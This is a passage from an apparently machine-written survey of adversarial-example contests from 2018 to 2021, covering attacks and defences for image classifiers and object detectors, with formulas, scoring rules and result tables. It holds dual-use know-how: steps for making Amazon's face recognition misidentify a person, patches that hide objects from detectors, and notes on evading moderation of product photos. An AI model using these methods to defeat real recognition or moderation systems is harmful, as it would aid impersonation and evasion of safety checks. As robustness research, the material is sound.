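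NorthwestSec, which came third in the targeted track, took smoothing directly from toshi-k. According to the Chinese blog post *CAAD-2018 Targeted Attack方向季军技术报告*, which summarizes the team's report, adversarially trained networks tend to have uneven gradients full of small traps, and smoothing removes many of them. The team also added a random change after every step, an idea from another 2017 entrant, to help the image escape the remaining traps. This explanation may well be right for the public ImageNet networks of the time, which were trained on one-step attacks and prone to gradient masking. It explains less well why smoothing also helped against NASNet, an ordinary network. Sharma and colleagues called the effect "not well-understood".

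### Attacking resized and shifted copies

*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), published in March, introduced the resizing used in Sharma's attack. Cihang Xie had taken second place in the 2017 defence track by randomly resizing and padding images, and the paper used the same operation for attack. An adversarial example that stops working after a small resize depends on details that another model may not share, so one that survives many resizes is more likely to transfer.

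At each step, the attack applies a random operation T to the image. With probability p, T enlarges the 299-pixel image to a random size below 330 pixels and pads it with zeros to 330. Otherwise T leaves it unchanged. The attack follows the momentum method but computes the gradient of J(T(x), y) instead of J(x, y), so at p = 0 it is the ordinary momentum attack. Raising p improves transfer but lowers success on the surrogate. The table gives untargeted success rates with p = 0.5 and a budget of 15, for attacks computed on Inception v3.

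| Attack | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | Ensemble adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative steps | 14.8% | 8.9% | 1.5% |
| With input diversity | 35.5% | 21.4% | 2.8% |
| With momentum | 36.6% | 27.5% | 4.7% |
| With both | 63.9% | 47.9% | 7.0% |

Input diversity and momentum each more than double the success rate on the ordinary networks, and combining them raises it further. Against the adversarially trained network, even the combination rarely succeeds. Using several surrogates, Xie and colleagues reached an average success rate of 73.0% against the best defences and baselines of the 2017 contest, 6.6 points more than the winning attack from that contest.

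*The Scissors Effect* (2026) finds that random resizing can harm transfer when the surrogate is a robust model. Resizing may therefore not have helped Sharma's final entry, which used only adversarially trained surrogates, although those networks were much less robust than ones trained with PGD. The team's published table doesn't show whether it helped, because it covers an earlier set of surrogates that still included Inception v3.

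A theoretical case for smoothing followed in April 2019, from Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*. Yinpeng Dong and Tianyu Pang had both been on TSAIL's CAAD team. They started from the observation that defences and ordinary networks rely on different regions of an image, so that an attack tuned to a surrogate's regions misses those of the defence. Their remedy was to attack many slightly shifted copies of the image at once, maximising

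$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, J\big(T_{ij}(x),\, y\big)$$

where T now shifts the image by i pixels one way and j the other, and w gives less weight to larger shifts. With shifts of up to 10 pixels in each direction there are 21 × 21 = 441 copies, and computing a gradient for each would be far too slow. Dong and colleagues avoid this in three steps:

1. The gradient of the sum is a weighted sum of the gradients at the shifted images, each shifted back to the original position.
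2. If the shifts are small, the gradient at a shifted image is roughly the same as the gradient at the original.
3. The sum is then just a weighted average of shifted copies of one gradient, which is the same as filtering that gradient with the weights W.

$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, T_{-i,-j}\Big(\nabla J\big|_{T_{ij}(x)}\Big) \;\approx\; \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, T_{-i,-j}\Big(\nabla J\big|_{x}\Big) \;=\; W * \nabla J\big|_{x}$$

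If the weights follow a bell curve, this is Gaussian smoothing, the operation that toshi-k and Sharma's team had already used.

The second step is the weak point. Dong and colleagues justify it by saying that convolutional networks are nearly insensitive to small shifts. But if a network were completely insensitive to them, its gradient would move with the image. Shifting the gradient back would then return the original gradient, and the average would contain no smoothing. The derivation requires the gradient to stay in place while the image moves, which is a different assumption. The method may therefore work for a different reason, perhaps because smooth, low-frequency perturbations transfer well.

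The best version of the attack combines smoothing with the earlier techniques. Without any access to the defences, it misled eight of them 82% of the time on average, including the guided denoiser and random resizing. Whatever the merits of the derivation, the paper named a trick from the contests and tested it systematically.

### Feature denoising

The winning defence also dealt with noise, but inside the network. The intermediate layers of an image classifier produce feature maps, grids of numbers that show how strongly a pattern is present at each place in the image. Xie and co-authors compared the feature maps of clean and attacked images in an ordinary ResNet-50. The high values lay mostly on the object in clean images but also appeared all over the background in attacked ones. Liao and colleagues had also seen small pixel changes grow into large internal ones when they built the guided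 denoiser. Xie's team admits it could show this noise in pictures but found it hard to measure.

The team's answer was a denoising block, which it inserted at several depths of a ResNet. The block works in three steps:

1. It computes a smoothed version of the feature map.
2. It passes the result through a 1 × 1 convolution, a layer that mixes the different feature maps at each position without using neighbouring positions.
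3. It adds the outcome to the original feature map.

For the smoothing, the best choice was non-local means, a method from image processing. It replaces the features at each position i with a weighted average over all positions j:

$$y_i = \frac{\sum_j f(x_i, x_j)\, x_j}{\sum_j f(x_i, x_j)}, \qquad f(x_i, x_j) = \exp\!\left(\frac{\theta(x_i)^{T} \phi(x_j)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here θ and φ are learned transformations and d is the number of feature maps. Positions with similar features get large weights, even if they are far apart in the image. So patches of fur on the same dog reinforce one another, while disturbances that vary from place to place tend to cancel out. The formula is almost the same as self-attention, the core operation of the transformer networks used in language processing.

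The disturbances cancel only if they are unrelated, and an attacker who knows about the block can make them correlated. The team therefore trained the entire network, including the blocks, on PGD examples computed through the blocks, and never used the blocks as a separate filter. The guided denoiser had not been trained this way.

This training required a lot of computation. Each update of the network used 30 PGD steps with a budget of 16, and no clean images. Training a single ResNet-152 took about 52 hours on 128 GPUs, equivalent to about 277 days on one GPU.

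The contest entry was a ResNeXt-101, a variant of ResNet, with a denoising block after each of its residual blocks, the repeated units that make up the network. It got 50.6% of the secret images right against all 48 attacks. TSAIL came second with 40.8%. None of the roughly 20 other entries reached 10%, and many scored below 1%.

### Blocks or training

In the team's own measurements, most of the robustness came from adversarial training, although the method is named after denoising. The table compares versions of ResNet-152. The white-box columns use targeted PGD with a random target label and a budget of 16. The last column applies the all-or-nothing rule to the five best attacks of 2017, with a budget of 32.

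| Network | White-box, 10 steps | White-box, 2,000 steps | Five 2017 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 52.5% | 39.2% | 43.1% |
| With four empty blocks | – | – | 44.1% |
| With four denoising blocks | 55.7% | 42.6% | 46.4% |
| With denoising blocks throughout | – | – | 49.5% |

In the ten-step test, the denoising blocks raised accuracy from 52.5% to 55.7%. The best earlier result under the same test was the disputed 27.9% of adversarial logit pairing, so adversarial training alone had already gained almost 25 points, though the comparison is inexact because the networks also differed. Against the five transfer attacks, the guided denoiser reached 0.04% and adversarial training alone reached 43.1%, which four denoising blocks raised to 46.4%.

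Only some of those 3.3 points come from denoising, because "empty" blocks, which contain the 1 × 1 convolution but no smoothing, gained a point on their own. Blocks that smooth only over neighbouring positions, with a mean, median or similar filter, scored between 43.6% and 44.4%, about the same as empty ones. Only the non-local version was clearly better against transfer attacks. Under white-box attack, every kind of smoothing beat the empty blocks. The team published no empty-block version of the network with blocks throughout, so some of that network's 6.4-point gain may come from the extra layers.

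The denoising blocks also raised accuracy on clean images from 62.3% to 65.3%, nearly as large a gain as under attack. Under the ten-step attack, the network without the blocks still correctly labeled about 84% of the images it had labeled correctly when clean, and the network with them 85%. After 2,000 steps, the figures were 63% and 65%. Much of the benefit therefore comes from better overall accuracy after adversarial training, and only a small part from extra resistance to attack. With ordinary training, the blocks left clean accuracy within 0.2 points of the original 78.9%.

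Smoothing alone can do harm. When the team removed the 1 × 1 convolution, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell to 52.1%, slightly below the network with no denoising blocks. Without the connection that adds back the original features, the network failed to train. Smoothing destroys useful detail as well as noise, and these two parts let the network learn how much smoothing to use.

FAIR & JHU might well have won without denoising. Subtracting the largest measured gain, 6.4 points, from the winning 50.6% leaves about 44%, still ahead of TSAIL. This is a rough estimate, since the contest used a different network, different images and many more attacks.

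The winning score also depends on what attackers had available. Few entrants probably had a PGD-trained ImageNet network to use as a surrogate, and a second team with the same resources might have attacked the winner more successfully. But the entry retained some robustness even without secrecy, with 40.4% accuracy against targeted attacks that had full access, 100 PGD steps and a budget of 16. *A Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Method for Probabilistic Adversarial Attack and Learning* (2020) is one of the later papers that tested stronger white-box attacks on Xie's networks.

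### Two bits per pixel

The third-placed defence came from Sharma and colleagues, who did not have 128 GPUs. It kept only the two most significant of the eight bits that store each pixel value, which sorts the values into four bins: 0–63, 64–127, 128–191 and 192–255. It then passed the coarse image to the five public adversarially trained networks. The team reasoned that, because no value could change by more than 32, keeping two bits "will remove the perturbation".

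An attacker who can change a value by up to 32 can move 192 of the 256 possible values, or 75%, into another bin. Each bin is 64 values wide, so every value in the two middle bins is within 32 steps of a neighboring bin. For example, adding 32 to 96 moves it into the bin above, and subtracting 32 from 95 moves it into the bin below. The only safe values are 0 to 31, which have no bin below them, and 224 to 255, which have none above.

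When a value crosses a bin boundary, the defence makes the change bigger. If the defence represents each bin by its lowest value, 96 becomes 64 and 128 stays 128, so a change of 32 in the input becomes a change of 64. Keeping only one bit wouldn't fully solve the problem, because values from 96 to 159 could still cross the one remaining boundary. It would also reduce the picture to two levels per colour.

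The method gives some protection against an attack that ignores it. For each value, only one direction leads across a bin boundary. If an attack changes every value by 32 in directions unrelated to the bins, and the values are evenly spread, about 37.5% cross a boundary and the rest stay in their original bins. The defence kept 39.6% accuracy against the seven-step momentum attack, compared with 30.1% for the guided denoiser. Targeted attacks almost never succeeded. But its accuracy fell to 2.0% against the doubled output of the attack network, which the same team was entering in the untargeted track.

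The team made two repairs. It added mild random noise to each image before discarding the bits. Because the attack network drives classifiers towards one label, "jigsaw puzzle", the team also made the defence return the second most probable class whenever that label came first. The table gives the defence's accuracy on the development images.

| Images | Two bits | With noise | With noise and label rule |
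|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 89.3% | 85.1% | 85.1% |
| One gradient sign step | 73.3% | 63.1% | 63.1% |
| Momentum | 39.6% | 44.2% | 44.2% |
| Doubled network output | 2.0% | 23.8% | 42.0% |

The noise somewhat lowers accuracy on clean and weakly attacked images but helps against both strong attacks. The label rule changes only the last row, where it adds 18 points. It works only against this attack network and others that favour the same label, and it mislabels every real photograph of a jigsaw. The team acknowledges that the gain required perfect knowledge of the attack.

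The rule nevertheless made sense in this contest. Under the all-or-nothing criterion, one attack that a defence can't handle limits its entire score, and the team knew its defence would face a very strong attack because it had entered its own. Without the rule, that attack alone would have limited the defence's score to about 24%.

With it, the defence still misclassified most images under the other entries' attacks. If its success against the momentum attack were independent of its success against the attack network, it would classify only about 19% of images correctly under both. It scored below 10% against all 48 attacks, which was enough for third place.

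## Live and industry contests in China, 2018 to 2021: faces, products and object detectors

CAAD's online tracks pitted attacks against classifiers that researchers had built for the contest. GeekPwn also held live contests that year, and one ended with an attack on a commercial face recognition service. From 2019, Alibaba ran contests on product photographs and object detectors.

### GeekPwn's live contests

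The first live contest took place in August 2018 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Under the announced format, each team got an unfamiliar image and had to alter it so that another team's classifier labelled it as an object the judges chose. KEEN's *GeekPwn 2018 Las Vegas* (2018) reports that the organisers matched the six teams at random and that TSAIL won. With so few teams, a lucky draw against a weak defence could have greatly affected the result.

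The second contest took place in Shanghai on 24 October. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese Hackers Crack Amazon Code So That Anyone Can Be Arnold Schwarzenegger*, teams had to make AI systems mistake a spacecraft for a stone, accept missiles as safe objects, and identify the television host Jiang Changjian as Schwarzenegger. The last task targeted Amazon's Rekognition service, whose model the teams couldn't inspect. A team called IYSWIM completed all three tasks and fooled Amazon's service in 20 minutes. The other five teams made about 90 attempts, all unsuccessful.

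GeekPwn credits IYSWIM's victory to the Schwarzenegger task and lists two members, Yuxin Wu and Cihang Xie, who were also on the winning defence team in the online contest. Yicai Global counts six members, perhaps confusing them with the six teams. The news headline overstates the result, since the team fooled the service about one man and did not break into Amazon's systems.

### Making one face look like another to a network

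Wu told Yicai Global that he had prepared with open-source code for FaceNet, a face recognition network designed at Google. FaceNet turns a photograph into a list of numbers, called features, so that two photographs of the same person get similar lists. The attack changes the host's photograph x until its features resemble those of a photograph t of the target:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; f(x + \delta) \cdot f(t)$$

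Here f(x) is the list of features and the dot is the inner product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the results. FaceNet scales every list to length 1. For two such lists a and b, ‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2a·b, so raising the inner product is the same as reducing the distance.

Suppose each list had only two numbers, (1, 0) for the host and (0, 1) for Schwarzenegger. Their inner product is 0. If the attack changes the host's features to (0.6, 0.8), their inner product is 0.8 with Schwarzenegger's features and 0.6 with the host's original features, so the network identifies the host as Schwarzenegger.

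This attack needs only a photograph of the target person, whereas the targeted attacks in earlier contests needed a surrogate that had learned the target label. Needing only a photograph is useful against a service whose training data and full list of celebrities are secret. To transfer, the altered photograph must also end up close to Schwarzenegger in Amazon's network, which may represent faces quite differently.

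In 2020 Hongjun Wang and three co-authors retested the method in *A Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Method for Probabilistic Adversarial Attack and Learning*. They paired ten celebrities with ten others and, with a budget of 16, tried to make three commercial services mistake the first person in each pair for the second. The table gives the number of successes out of ten.

| Attack | Clarifai | AWS (Amazon) | Azure (Microsoft) |
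|---|---|---|---|
| GeekPwn method | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| NAttack | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Wang's new attack | 8 | 2 | 1 |

NAttack searches for a distribution of adversarial images and estimates gradients instead of computing them. The new attack uses the same local FaceNet and feature-matching goal as the GeekPwn method but takes its steps differently. It keeps a running average of past gradients, as the momentum method does, and also tracks their squares so that it takes smaller steps for pixel values with large gradients. It then repeats the search from where the last one ended, producing a series of adversarial images instead of one.

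Wang's group counted a success for the new attack only if every image in the series fooled the service, a rule adapted from CAAD's all-or-nothing criterion. That makes the 8, 2 and 1 successes more impressive, though images from one continuous search are probably similar. Ten pairs are too few to estimate success rates precisely. Still, the new attack failed on most pairs at Amazon and Microsoft, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that such services are "extremely vulnerable".

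GeekPwn's score of zero against Amazon's model is consistent with the Shanghai result. The winning team in Shanghai needed only one success on one face, and Amazon may have changed its model since then. GeekPwn also published no perturbation budget, so the winning image may have contained larger changes than the retest allowed. The 90 failures by the other teams suggest that the task was hard in 2018 too.

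An attacker who can keep querying the service may do better. *When George Clooney Is Not George Clooney* describes a genetic algorithm that repeatedly adds noise to a celebrity's picture, without access to the model. It fooled Amazon's celebrity recognition service 86.6% of the time and that of Naver, a Korean company, every time. Judging by the title, the aim was only to prevent recognition, not to make the service return a chosen name.

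In a later Chinese competition, summarised in Fraunhofer AISEC's *Artificial Intelligence Security Competition (AISC)*, leading teams attacked face recognition with adversarial patches, which alter one area of a picture heavily instead of the whole picture slightly. A 2025 contest at a biometrics conference tested defences instead. In one of its two tracks, entrants had to tell attacked faces from clean ones, a kind of defence that the rules of the Adversarial Vision Challenge had made useless.

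### Alibaba's contests on products and ImageNet

Alibaba ran its contests on Tianchi, its platform for data science competitions. The first on adversarial images was attached to IJCAI, a large AI conference, in 2019. It had the same three tracks as the 2017 contest but used new data. IJCAI (2019) describes 110,000 product images in 110 categories and calls the contest the first of its kind to use pictures from online shopping. The description gives no perturbation budget, scoring formula or results, and IJCAI's competitions page adds only that the session took place on 15 August.

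One of the organisers, Yuan He, worked on Alibaba's automatic content moderation. A shopping site has to check the pictures its users upload, and a seller with a banned product has a reason to alter them to avoid detection. The seller can edit the image file directly and doesn't have to fool a camera.

Attacks on products can also work through a camera. For *Bias-based Universal Adversarial Patch Attack for Automatic Check-out* (2020), researchers photographed four products from five angles and four distances. Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, recognised the products in all 80 pictures, and its rival JD recognised them in 95%. The researchers then photographed the products again with printed patches stuck on them. In the published examples, the services misidentified milk as decorations and a plastic cup as aluminium foil.

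However, an attack that fools an ImageNet classifier may still fail against a shopping service. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) compares transfer attacks with a budget of 16/255 on image search by Google, Baidu, Taobao and JD, among other services. In its case study, every attack fooled VGG-16, an older network trained on ImageNet, but only the paper's own attack fooled all the commercial services. That attack uses CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, as its surrogate. The other attacks may have relied too much on what networks trained on ImageNet have in common.

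Alibaba continued with the Security AI Challenger programme, a series that included rounds on face recognition and ImageNet. *Attack-ImageNet*, Equationliu's code page for the third-placed ImageNet entry, describes a PGD attack with steps that shrink over time. The attack averages the logits of several adversarially trained networks and computes the loss on rescaled and mirrored copies of the image, much as input diversity does with random resizing. It also combines an untargeted goal with a targeted one.

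The surrogates were the networks that Facebook released after winning CAAD's defence track. Anyone could download them and use them to attack other defences.

### The object detection challenge of 2020

The programme's fourth round, with Tsinghua University, targeted object detectors and was part of the AnalytiCup, a set of contests at the data conference CIKM 2020. A classifier gives a whole picture one label, while a detector draws a box around each object it finds and labels the object. The detector calculates a confidence score for each of many candidate boxes and reports those above a threshold. An attack can therefore hide an object by pushing the scores of all its boxes below the threshold.

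Entrants received 1,000 photographs of 500 by 500 pixels from COCO, a standard collection for object detection, and had to hide the objects in them from four detectors. The organisers named two of the detectors, YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN, and kept the other two secret. According to the organisers' text, reproduced in *DetDak* (FenHua, 2020), the contest covered 20 kinds of object and was the first in the world to combine known and hidden detectors.

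An attack could change up to 2% of the pixels in a picture, in at most ten separate patches, with no limit on how much each pixel changed. *Code for paper 'Fooling Object Detectors'* gives the 2% limit as 5,000 pixels and explains that pixels touching at a corner belong to the same patch.

Liu, Zhu and Huang (2020), in *Efficient Warm Restart Adversarial Attack for Object Detection*, give the score for one picture and one detector as

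$$S = \Big(2 - \frac{R}{5000}\Big)\Big(1 - \frac{\min(B, B')}{B}\Big)$$

R is the number of changed pixels, B is the number of boxes in the original picture, and B′ is the number in the altered one. The final score adds up the scores for all pictures and all four detectors, so it cannot exceed 8,000.

In a picture with four boxes, an attack that removes all four by changing 5,000 pixels scores 1 × 1 = 1, while one that removes only three by changing 1,000 pixels scores 1.8 × 0.75 = 1.35. The formula favours small changes so strongly that a partial success can beat a complete one. It also counts boxes without checking what is in them, so an attack that hides a person but makes the detector report a dog that isn't there leaves the count unchanged and gains nothing.

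### Why the patches became thin

Earlier patches against detectors were compact. *DPatch* (2018) describes a small patch that works against both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, wherever it is placed in the picture. A solid patch is easy to print and stick on an object, but Bao (2020), in *Sparse Adversarial Attack to Object Detection*, argues that it wastes pixels when only a limited number can be changed. Bao's entry, which came fourth, used crosses centred on the objects instead.

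On an object 200 pixels wide and 200 high, a solid square of 20 by 20 pixels changes 400 pixels, and a cross one pixel thick that spans the whole object changes 399. YOLOv4 reduces the picture to a coarse grid, where each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, and calculates its features on that grid. The square touches at most four cells, while the cross touches at least 13 of the roughly 49 that the object covers. These counts somewhat overstate the difference, because each feature also responds to pixels outside its own cell.

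The same calculation may explain why Faster R-CNN is harder to fool. Its features lie on a much finer grid of 4-by-4-pixel cells, so the cross touches only about 100 of the object's 2,500. It also works in two stages, first proposing regions and then classifying each one from all the features inside it. Wu, Dai and Xia (2020) argue in *DPAttack*, the report on the second-placed entry, that this design reduces the effect of small local changes.

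### DPAttack in detail

DPAttack spreads its changes over each object in one of two shapes. One is a grid of horizontal and vertical lines, and the other is an outline that the team calls an asteroid. The attack works like this:

1. Run the detector on the clean picture and centre a shape on each box it finds. Together the shapes form a mask M, which is 1 at the pixels to be changed and 0 elsewhere.
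2. Colour the masked pixels black.
3. Compute how far the detector's scores exceed its threshold.
4. Move every masked pixel value one step against the sign of the gradient, keeping it between 0 and 255.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no box remains or the attack reaches its maximum number of steps.

The loss in step 3 is

$$L(\delta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{c=1}^{C} \max\big(0,\; f_i^c(x \cdot (1 - M) + \delta \cdot M) - t\big)$$

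where δ holds the colours of the patch, f is the score that the detector gives to class c for candidate box i, and t is the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 contribute 0.4, 0.1 and 0. Once a box is below the threshold it no longer counts, so the attack works only on boxes that are still visible. A false box that appears during the attack counts at once, which suits a contest that penalises them.

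This loss stops lowering a box's score as soon as the score falls below the threshold, a drawback the team doesn't discuss. The box's score may then be only just below the threshold on the known detector, so a hidden detector that scores the box slightly higher could still detect it.

The table shows how the shapes performed when Wu and colleagues attacked each detector separately. "Hidden" is the share of pictures in which no box remained. The highest possible score for one detector is 2,000. The number after "asteroid" is the shape's scale relative to the object's box.

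| Shape | YOLOv4: hidden | Pixels changed | Score | Faster R-CNN: hidden | Pixels changed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid, 0.8 | 96.2% | 0.89% | 1,515 | 65.4% | 1.05% | 1,241 |
| Asteroid, 1.0 | 100% | 1.14% | 1,401 | 78.8% | 1.27% | 1,203 |
| Grid, 1 × 1 line | 75% | 0.45% | 1,423 | 15.3% | 0.55% | 906 |
| Grid, 2 × 2 lines | 100% | 0.87% | 1,457 | 61.5% | 1.10% | 1,160 |
| Grid, 3 × 3 lines | 100% | 1.29% | 1,305 | 86.5% | 1.47% | 1,076 |
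| Grid, 4 × 4 lines | 100% | 1.54% | 1,158 | 84.6% | 1.63% | 1,017 |
| Best shape for each picture | 98.3% | 0.87% | 1,563 | 76.5% | 0.98% | 1,436 |

Against YOLOv4, a grid with two lines in each direction hides every object, and each further line lowers the score. Against Faster R-CNN, a third line raises the share of pictures in which every object is hidden from 61.5% to 86.5%, but the score still falls. So the scoring formula, as well as the 2% limit, pushed entrants towards thin patches, and none of the shapes used the full 2% on average. An attacker who only wanted to hide objects from Faster R-CNN would have chosen a denser grid than the contest rewarded.

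Choosing the best shape for each picture raises the score against Faster R-CNN by almost 200 points, because objects differ in size and position and no single shape works best for all of them. This gain is larger than that from any change to a single shape, except going from one line to two.

All the "hidden" percentages except in the last row match multiples of 1/52 to within rounding (65.4% is 34 out of 52, for example), so the team probably compared the shapes on only 52 pictures. If so, the gap between three lines and four against Faster R-CNN is a single picture. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Bao published a test against a solid square with the same number of pixels, so the case for thin patches rests on how detectors work and on the contest ranking, in which several leading entries used them.

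### The winning entry and the hidden detectors

A gradient shows how to recolour a chosen pixel, but an attack can't adjust the choice of pixels in small steps, because each pixel is either changed or left alone. DPAttack avoids this problem by fixing the shapes in advance. The winners, a team from Chongqing University of Technology, used the gradient to choose the positions. Liu and colleagues ran both known detectors on the picture, picked the pixels with the largest gradients and joined them with lines. Joining nearest neighbours kept the number of changed pixels low, and a connected line counted as one patch, so attacking a picture with more than ten objects did not break the rules.

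They then repeated the selection up to ten times, each time starting from the already altered picture. Early on, the attack mostly affects a few easily hidden objects, and the largest gradients cluster there. Once those objects are nearly hidden, the largest gradients move to the others. Selecting all the pixels at the start would have neglected the objects that are harder to hide.

The entry scored 3,761, or 47% of the maximum, and came first among 1,701 teams. It probably lost most of the remaining points on the hidden detectors. Bao reports that the fourth-placed method scored 1,610 points on YOLOv4, 1,174 on Faster R-CNN, and 356 on the two hidden detectors together. That last score is 9% of the 4,000 points available, though Bao calls it "considerable transferability". The ranking therefore mostly measured skill at white-box attacks, and a team could gain more by attacking the known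 detectors with fewer changed pixels than by improving transfer.

The winners' attacks transferred somewhat better, at least in one respect. When Liu and colleagues attacked only Faster R-CNN, they scored more than 2,600. A single detector can contribute at most 2,000 points, so at least 600 came from detectors they had not attacked, though some of these may have come from YOLOv4, the other known detector. Attacking both known detectors gave about 3,560. The team gained the last 200 points by adjusting the number of selected pixels to each picture, 10 for easy ones and 35 for hard ones. Few changes were enough to fool the known detectors on easy pictures, so the team changed fewer pixels there and largely gave up on fooling the hidden detectors.

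Other teams chose positions differently. *Fooling Object Detectors*, by Zhang, Wang and Ruan, describes an entry that first maps which pixels matter most, turns the map into a mask that satisfies both limits, and then runs PGD inside the mask. The entry finished 17th.

In March 2020, before the contest, *Category-wise Attack* (2020) had already adapted a sparse attack, which changes few pixels, from classifiers to detectors. The contest added a limit on separate patches, which made entrants connect their pixels. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) notes that DPAttack's inventors followed it with RPAttack, which changes even fewer pixels. *To Make Yourself Invisible with Adversarial Semantic Contours* (2023) criticises fixed grids because their shape is unrelated to the object, and places the changes along the object's outline instead.

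These thin patterns are suited to altered files rather than the physical world, where a line one pixel thick would probably disappear when photographed from a different distance. The contest's results are therefore less informative about a person hiding from a surveillance camera, for example, than about uploaded pictures.

### What the organisers and entrants published

The detection challenge is the best documented of these contests. CEUR-WS's *Proceedings of the CIKM AnalytiCup 2020* (2021) has a section on it, with papers by several leading teams that give the rules, the methods and some measurements. These papers show, for example, how little the hidden detectors contributed.

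The organisers of GeekPwn's live contests issued press releases with the winners' names but no perturbation budgets, altered images or scores. Researchers can test the face attack only because Wang's group later described and reran it. A description of the 2019 product challenge's tasks and data is available, as is code from at least one leading team in the ImageNet round. Alibaba and Tsinghua later ran two contests at the CVPR 2021 conference, and this time the organisers wrote papers about them, including *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021).

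## The CVPR 2021 contest on attacking adversarially trained models

In early 2021 Tsinghua University, Alibaba and the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign ran an attack-only contest. Entrants wrote white-box attacks, which the organisers ran on adversarially trained models from published papers. It was one of two contests attached to a workshop at CVPR, a computer vision conference, and the other had no limit on pixel changes. *Call for Papers and Participation of challenges with $100K* (Su, 2021) announced a shared prize pool of $100,000 and a deadline of 31 March.

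### Defences that weak tests had overrated

Other defences, like adversarial logit pairing, lost most of their reported robustness when retested. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, retested 49 models from recent papers and found lower robust accuracy than reported for all but one. Robust accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models, and by more than 30 for eight of those. For one CIFAR-10 defence, bilateral adversarial training, it fell from 66.9% to 26.9%.

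In the organisers' report, *Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2021) argue that such errors hold back work on defences because nobody can tell which ideas are effective. They hoped the contest would produce better tests.

The organisers chose only adversarially trained targets because these were the best defences known, always gave an image the same label, and had gradients that an attacker could compute. This excluded the random and non-differentiable designs that had produced misleading results in many earlier tests. A few targets were still hard to test properly. The secret models included a version of bilateral adversarial training, and one of the known models used feature scattering, for which Croce and Hein had measured a robust accuracy of 36.6%, compared with the reported 60.6%.

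### Targets, budgets and scoring

| Stage | Models | Images from each dataset | Teams that went on |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 known | 1,000 | 100 |
| Second | 15 secret | The same 1,000 | 20 |
| Final | The same 15 secret | 10,000 | – |

Each set had 13 CIFAR-10 classifiers and two ImageNet classifiers. The known set included a TRADES model, and the secret set included a feature denoising network. Both methods had won defence tracks in 2018. The organisers kept the second set secret so that nobody could tune an attack to it. Seven of its 15 models came from papers led by Tianyu Pang or Yinpeng Dong, both organisers, and five of those seven came from a single paper, so the set was less varied than it looks.

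Attacks were untargeted, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. For an attack A, a set of models M and a set D of images x with correct labels y, the score was the average misclassification rate:

$$\mathrm{Score}(A) = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{m \in M} \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \mathbf{1}\{m(A(x)) \neq y\}$$

A score of 51% therefore corresponds to an average robust accuracy of 49%. The score also includes mistakes that the models make without any attack, so a model with 85% clean accuracy contributes a misclassification rate of at least 15%.

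An attack had to average fewer than 100 gradient computations and 200 predictions per image, with each gradient also counting as a prediction. An attack that misled the model after five gradient steps on one image could therefore use the other 95 on a harder one, and the leading teams made heavy use of this. The whole run had to finish within three hours on one Nvidia V100 GPU.

Attacks could use only the models' logits and the gradients computed from them, not the outputs of inner layers. The organisers also asked for attacks that were not specific to any one model.

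### AutoAttack

Entrants could start from two recent methods. One was AutoAttack, the ensemble of four attacks that Croce and Hein had used for their retests. They had traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and its usual loss, cross-entropy.

Their replacement, Auto-PGD, adjusts the step size as it runs, so that it searches widely at first and then more finely around the best image found. It begins with steps of twice the perturbation budget and checks its progress at set points, which in a run of 100 steps come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the step size did not change at the last check and the highest loss has not risen since. After each halving, it returns to the image with the highest loss so far.

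Cross-entropy fails when a model is extremely confident. Suppose the logits for three classes are 300, 100 and 50, and the first class is correct. The second class then has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient also becomes zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. A model can therefore appear robust just because its logits are large. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model with this problem, and dividing its logits by a constant made PGD much more effective.

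Their alternative is the difference of logits ratio (DLR). For an image that the model labels correctly, it is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - z_{(2)}}{z_y - z_{(3)}}$$

where z_y is the logit of the correct class and z₍₂₎ and z₍₃₎ are the second- and third-highest logits. In the example this is −200/250 = −0.8, and it stays at −0.8 if all the logits become ten times larger or smaller. It rises to zero as the second class catches up with the correct one.

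AutoAttack combines four attacks:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, run once.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted version of DLR, run once for each of the nine most likely wrong classes.
- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, also run for nine classes.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's scores but no gradients, with up to 5,000 queries.

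In AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, much like CAAD's all-or-nothing criterion. The 19 white-box runs take 100 steps each, so an image that withstands them all requires about 1,900 steps. This made the unmodified AutoAttack far too slow for the contest.

### Output-diversified initialisation

The other starting point was a way to make PGD's restarts more useful with little extra computation. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) observed in *Diversity Can Be Transferred* that PGD's random starting points have different pixel values but produce nearly the same logits, so the restarts explore little that is new.

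Their method, output-diversified initialisation (ODI), draws a random number between −1 and 1 for each class. These numbers form a list w, which is a direction in the space of logits. Before the attack proper, ODI takes two steps of size ε that push the logits f(x) in that direction:

$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_k + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_k}\, w \cdot f(x_k))\big)$$

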